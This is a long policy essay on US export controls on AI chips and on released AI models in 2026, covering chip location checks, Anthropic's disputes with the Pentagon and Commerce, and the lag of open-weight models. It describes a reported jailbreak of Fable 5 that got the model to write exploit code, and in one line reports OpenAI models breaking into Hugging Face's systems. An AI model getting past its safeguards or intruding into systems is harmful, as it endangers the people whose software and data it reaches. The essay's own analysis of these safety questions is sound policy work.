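The administration also used licences in its trade talks with Beijing. In May 2025 it sent the leading makers of chip-design software letters requiring licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after the two governments agreed to ease trade restrictions, including China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

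The next rule had a clear security reason, because companies on the Entity List could avoid the list's restrictions by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Exporters called this the Affiliates Rule. BIS suspended it about six weeks later in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Miller & Chevalier attribute the pause to the trade negotiations. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The Bureau noted that the 2018 Act lets it make such changes without asking for public comment.

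Miller & Chevalier see a wider shift towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. Foreign policy is one of the Act's stated purposes, so bargaining with another government does not automatically count as repurposing. Nor did the State Department's delay of an encryption licence over China's human rights record. The Affiliates Rule is a harder case because BIS had given a specific reason for it, the risk that subsidiaries would pass on restricted goods, and the trade talks did not reduce that risk. Governments have always traded concessions, and a control that officials can lift may be worth more in a negotiation than one they cannot. But Beijing also learns from each exchange that it can remove American security controls by restricting something American companies need. When Trump met President Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats held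 a news conference to pressure him over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### The case for managed sales

Defenders of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. AI developers write software for a particular family of chips, and rewriting it for another is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers can buy good Nvidia chips, they will keep using Nvidia's software, and Huawei, the main Chinese rival, will lose the customers and revenue it needs to improve. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Defenders also argue that a total ban gives Huawei a protected market and leaves Washington with nothing to withhold in a crisis.

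The argument is serious, but it works only if the Chinese government lets companies become dependent on American chips. After H20 sales resumed, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. That October, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Beijing apparently recognised the dependence as clearly as Lutnick did, and it was already supporting Chinese chipmakers before the American controls began.

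Any benefit from dependence would also take years, while a chip can train a model as soon as it arrives. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. If other Chinese developers are also short of chips, each sale gives them computing power they could not easily get from Huawei.

The dependence argument is stronger for countries that are not rivals. In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged the administration to withdraw the Diffusion Rule, partly because its caps would push customers towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block. Selling to a customer in Poland or India is much less dangerous than selling to a Chinese military laboratory.

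### Chips that report their location

Selling more chips abroad also gives smugglers more chances to divert them. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require companies to equip advanced chips with location verification before exporting them, Nellis reported for Reuters. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to introduce the requirement, according to the legislation tracker Legis1.

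The simplest method relies on the speed of light. It could work as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a signal must travel to the chip and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that developers have demonstrated the technique on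 Nvidia's H100s.

The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because a machine in Singapore could then reply in place of a chip in Beijing. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but officials would notice that it had stopped replying.

#### Nvidia's objection and Beijing's suspicion

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post opposing back doors in chips and kill switches that would let someone disable them remotely. He cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access creates a central weakness for attackers and destroys customers' trust. He accepted optional software that customers control, such as a tool for finding a lost phone, but said that a permanent hardware feature was different.

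The comparison with Clipper is only partly right. Clipper would have let an agency with the escrowed keys decrypt the calls it intercepted, whereas this type of location check reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the customer's data. The bill also did not require a kill switch. But Clipper failed partly because foreign customers had no reason to buy a product that an American agency could use against them, and that objection applies to any feature that sends information to the US government. The bill as introduced required Commerce to study further security mechanisms. Once every exported chip has a secure channel for checking its location, officials might want to use that channel to check what the chip is computing or to switch it off.

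Beijing had raised its own objections a few days before Reber's post, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator had an interest in promoting Chinese chips, so its alarm is weak evidence of real danger. It is better evidence that location checks could reduce sales in China and so undermine the strategy of dependence. In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as threats to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

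#### The supporters' reply

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that location checks based on response times protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It argues that without them officials must choose between broad restrictions, which send customers to Chinese suppliers, and generous exports, which let smugglers divert chips on a large scale. With the checks, officials could approve more sales and concentrate on the suspicious ones. This is the best argument for the bill, since the checks would make a narrower control workable. But it depends on officials relaxing the broader restrictions once the checks exist, which the bill cannot guarantee.

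In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected that the required checks were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill and nothing in writing to support his account, and Nvidia did not comment.

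Nvidia's later conduct supports him. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (1 December 2026) reported that Nvidia would require foreign "neocloud" companies, which rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia runs the software, which it introduced a year earlier for customers to monitor their own chips. Using it is now a condition of business for some of them, although no law yet requires it.

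### Smuggling and the bills before Congress

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes the smuggling as large-scale and considers location checks as a way to enforce the rules.

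Prosecutors have brought larger cases. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, but Legis1 gives a count of 42 to 0.

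BIS has also imposed heavy penalties on companies. Miller & Chevalier report that Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in the Bureau's history. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $140 million in penalties and forfeitures for sales to an alias of a Chinese military university. Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year, and the Bureau asked for $215 million more for the next. But it added no names to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, while the administration held back from new restrictions that might upset Beijing.

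Congress is now trying to limit that discretion. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill was likely to include the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The MATCH Act concerns the equipment that China needs to make its own chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach all three bills to the final package. Congress had not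 yet voted on the package.

The encryption bills of the 1990s would have reduced the executive's power to refuse exports, and the executive avoided them by relaxing its own rules. The AI Overwatch Act would reduce the executive's power to approve exports, because the bill's sponsors do not trust the president to keep a security control in place when he can grant exceptions in return for payment.

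## The first controls on released AI models, 2026

Export rules had reached the chips that run AI models and, on paper, the weights of models that developers kept private, but before June 2026 no agency had used those rules to restrict a model that the public was already using. Developers also set their own restrictions, and Anthropic's led to two disputes with the Trump administration. The Pentagon thought Anthropic's terms of use were too strict, and the Commerce Department thought the company's filters were too weak.

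### Controls that the developer holds

Anthropic controls its models through contracts, software and its choice of customers. Its usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with Claude, its family of models. With the Pentagon, Anthropic had only that promise. It could not enforce the policy technically or see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

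Anthropic also runs filters, which it calls classifiers, on its commercial models. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with a cyberattack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wide margin annoys users by blocking some legitimate requests, but it also means that someone who gets past the filter may have reached only something harmless. Engineers call any method of getting past a model's safeguards a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that reach only into the margin from narrow ones that unlock a particular harmful ability and universal ones that unlock a whole class of them.

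The strictest control is to decide who gets a model at all. Fortune (2026) reported that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, used it for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The arrangement let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. But Anthropic, a private company, chose the defenders, and one of them, Amazon, was a major investor in it.

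On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had a much wider safety margin than any earlier release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The Pentagon's dispute over terms of use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn officials asked the company to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that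 AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

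Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. The Pentagon had a fair point, since governments normally decide, within the law, how their armed forces use what they buy. But officials could have acted on that principle by buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help them switch.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the designation under a defence procurement statute, along with the wider ban, was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had justified the label mainly by claiming that Anthropic had back-door access to its own software after delivery. After backing away from that claim, the government was left arguing that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. The judge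 also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and told the company "we are very close here". After the ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 25 September the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion Hegseth had ordered under a 2018 procurement law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The vote was two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

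Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the clearest sign that officials repurposed a security power to win a contract dispute. A department that feared sabotage probably would not have proposed forcing the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it. The appeals ruling is evidence against this interpretation, because two judges thought the record supported a real risk, though they applied a different law from the one in the California case.

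### An executive order that promised no licences

The administration was also deciding how much say it wanted over new models. Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the order that he signed on 2 June a scaled-back version. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework along these lines:

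1. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

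Trump ruled out reading these provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That promise covered only the section on the framework, and another clause preserved every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The letter Commerce sent Anthropic ten days later therefore did not violate the order, although a company that had relied on the promise had little reason to expect such a letter.

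The order left the technical judgement to the NSA, as the State Department had done when it reviewed ciphers, and the criteria were again secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that major developers might decline to take part. It also warned that attackers could target federal systems holding sensitive details about models, much the same objection cryptographers had made to stores of escrowed keys.

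### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He did not explain what had created the risk.

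Like the is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD in 2022, this letter took effect immediately. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. A client of the firm later sued the government over the letter.

Lutnick had not restricted Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The encryption rules of the 1990s had also affected Americans, but those customers could still get a weaker version of the product, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and had to use its older models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models.

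### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is the part of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. In both cases Lutnick went beyond earlier practice:

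| | Earlier practice | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Source code, technical information and, from 2025, some model weights | The model itself |
| What counts as an export | Sending the item abroad or releasing it to a foreign person | Any foreign person's access, including remote use |
| Who needs a licence | Usually exporters to particular customers or countries | Anthropic, for every foreign person anywhere |

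The regulations define controlled "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify an item that Mythos or Fable was required for. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had usually sent such letters about particular customers in China who might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and had often followed them with public rules.

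*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains why it matters which part of an AI system an export control covers. The weights fit the law best because someone can send them. But when a customer uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text travels. A control on weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

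Officials could instead have argued that some of the text was controlled, since instructions for building a cyberweapon may be information required to use one. That argument supports banning dangerous answers, but it justifies banning all foreign use only if the filters cannot stop those answers. The legal case for the letter therefore depended on how serious the jailbreak was.

The third possibility is that remote use is itself an export. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing, still on its website, suggest that it is not, for software as well as for computing power, provided nobody transfers technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought the department did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but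 not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt. BIS's later conduct supports it, since the bureau's November 2026 rule on rented computing power mostly relies on licensing the chips.

The regulation on military intelligence is tied to named countries, but the licence requirement applied worldwide, to a Canadian programmer as well as a Chinese officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as unprecedented.

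#### Who reviewed the decision

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, collected in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

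S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. His answer fits the regulation on military intelligence, which provides for such letters, but is less convincing for the emerging-technology power, which has its own process.

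In 2026 the Commerce Department could restrict two AI models without the formal agreement of any other department, whereas in 1992 objections from the Defense Department and NSA kept the State Department from giving up its licensing of encryption software. Other officials were involved informally in 2026, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined the talks with Anthropic the following Monday.

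### How serious the bypass was

Officials and Anthropic agree that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that the government learned of their report. The two sides disagree about how much danger this revealed and how Anthropic responded.

Sacks, who no longer worked for the White House, gave the officials' version in public. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as giving people a working cyberweapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly used export controls against a company that "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of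 Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reports the administration's view that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

Anthropic first gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the letter. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, known flaws. Testers from the American and British governments and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

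By 30 June Anthropic had examined the report more closely and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. As its best evidence that the finding was minor, it reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, produced the same demonstration. If so, a foreign spy gained nothing from Fable 5 that other models did not already offer. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and it covered only the flaws in the report. The method in the report might have exposed harder flaws if somebody had kept trying.

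Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and was on the American team that renegotiated the Wassenaar entry on hacking tools. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that removing it would make the model worse for defenders. More than 80 security executives and experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By her account, the others had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

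Within 18 days, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, so officials were right that the company could do something about the problem. Moussouris was right about the drawback, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Kessler told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risk and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness.

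The concern about Fable 5's filters also does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given that model fewer safeguards and restricted it to trusted partners, so a jailbreak of Fable gave those partners no new capabilities. Lutnick may have worried that the partners' foreign employees could pass Mythos 5 on, but he did not say so in the passages reporters have published.

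#### Suspicions of retaliation

Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth celebrated the letter, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The August ruling found that one part of the administration had retaliated against Anthropic, so the suspicion is reasonable.

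There is less evidence that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility to Anthropic. Its officials had a real report from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. They met Anthropic's staff almost daily and withdrew the controls in less than three weeks, whereas the Pentagon was still defending its designation in September. Officials also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, to limit a release later in June. Hostility may have made them less patient with Anthropic, but they could also have acted as they did because they were alarmed, in a hurry and had no rules to follow.

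### How the controls ended

The restrictions came off in stages, and OpenAI's next model went through a similar process at the same time:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Small group of partners | Public | Not released |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| 26 June | Approved organisations | Nobody | Small group of partners |
| 1 July | Approved organisations | Public | Small group of partners |
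| 8 July | Approved organisations | Public | Government approves a broad launch |

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations listed in an annex to his letter and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic had previously chosen its own partners under Project Glasswing, but now the government decided which of them could regain access. The first to regain it were American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials over access for its other partners, including foreign ones, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

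Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models that day, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for current and future releases. Commerce could bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided no notice, hearing or appeal. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, rather than to Amodei. Amodei had taken a hands-off role in the talks to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a story in Fortune (2026).

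The promise about future releases resembles the key recovery bargain of 1996. Unlike key recovery, testing the next model before release addresses the danger behind the control, that hacking tools would reach hostile governments, so the case that Commerce repurposed its export power is weaker. Even so, officials used a power over foreign access to gain a say over when American customers would get future models, which Congress had not voted on.

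#### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had sued the government on 23 June. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and the letter covered some of its programmers, who were Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued in its complaint that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

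Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Phil Karn's encryption lawsuit ended in much the same way. No judge in Legion's case ruled on whether using a model from abroad is an export, and a future commerce secretary could make the same claim in another letter.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

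OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. Instead it announced that it was starting, at the government's request, with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news in a public post and said the company was working towards a general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

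OpenAI received no public order, and officials described the process as cooperation. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it a reason to cooperate. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", and added that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In his view, then, the government needed few written rules because it could act against a company that did not cooperate.

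*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that the June controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict dangerous models temporarily. It objects that the administration sets the standard, picks the early users and approves the release date without a statute or published rules.

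The term "licensing" overstates what is known, because a developer that refused a request would not be breaking any published rule, though it would have to guess whether Commerce would respond with a letter. A formal licence would in one way burden a developer less, since officials who issue licences under a statute normally have criteria to apply and deadlines to meet.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

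The White House finished the framework in early August, as the executive order required, but did not publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still not public. A month later Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank article, returned to the subject in Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Fable 5 in June.

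There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the hacking tasks that the NSA uses to test models would help a developer prepare for the test, and might help an attacker too. But those reasons do not explain why officials cannot publish how long a review lasts, who makes the final decision, or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told the group it would not produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

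## Whether controls on AI models can last, and who may capture them

The White House's secret framework subjects certain closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, to review. It reportedly does not cover open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). How long a control on a closed model can keep hacking tools from hostile governments therefore depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same things. Officials could capture a control and use it for their own ends, such as favouring friends, whether or not it still keeps those tools from hostile governments.

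### The case that models will spread as ciphers did

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the usual lesson of the encryption controls, which is that export rules struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost. Open weights are software of this kind. Once a developer publishes them, it can't monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

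Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the Amazon report on Fable 5, thinks the June controls mostly hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she compared them with the weak ciphers that browsers carried in the 1990s and concluded that over-controlling dual-use technology "only weakens your own side". Anthropic's new filter passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which she thinks slows the routine coding and debugging that make up much of defenders' work. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers could use Chinese models, or American ones that the letter did not cover, such as GPT-5.5.

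Weak ciphers, however, stayed in products for decades and exposed people who did not know they were there. An oversensitive filter does not create that kind of vulnerability, and Anthropic can loosen it at any time. It does delay the discovery of some flaws, but that harm is easier to reverse.

Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that other governments learn from a sudden ban not to depend on American AI. The day after the June letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promised borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. But large models take longer than a day or two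 to train, so the letter probably changed the advertising more than the products.

Satellite navigation is better evidence for their argument. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an ally. A power to cut off AI models could likewise lead other countries to build their own, even if officials seldom used it. Galileo, Europe's system, also shows how slowly an expensive technology spreads. Europe needed years to build the satellites, while a few volunteers with scanners could rebuild PGP.

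### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the date when a publicly sold closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier releases he lists were two to six months behind when they came out.

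His figures also suggest how long the June controls could have mattered. On the index he used, Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score of 323, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the first to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 323 but less than 337. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had kept his controls in place, foreigners could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score than Fable 5, on 4 November, 145 days after his letter. A month later they could have downloaded Ergo, from the company whose researchers had reported the Fable 5 bypass.

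But Lutnick was worried about hacking, where open models are usually further behind. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). If that lag also applied to Fable 5, an open model would match its hacking ability between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

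Open models could take longer than AISI estimated to catch up with the newest closed models. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon they would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. In July AISI and the American testing office CAISI also tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 41 attempts to exploit recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a program, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have done as well with them.

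Moussouris was therefore too quick to say that the controls did nothing to slow attackers who used open or foreign models. In June, no open model came close to the best closed ones at the hardest attacks. But attackers don't always need the best model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release.

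AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. On that view, a control that delays attackers by five months is worthwhile if defenders keep their access. The June letter did not meet that condition, because it led Anthropic to switch off both models for everybody. Defenders outside the largest companies may also depend on open models. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July.

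#### Who uses the Chinese models

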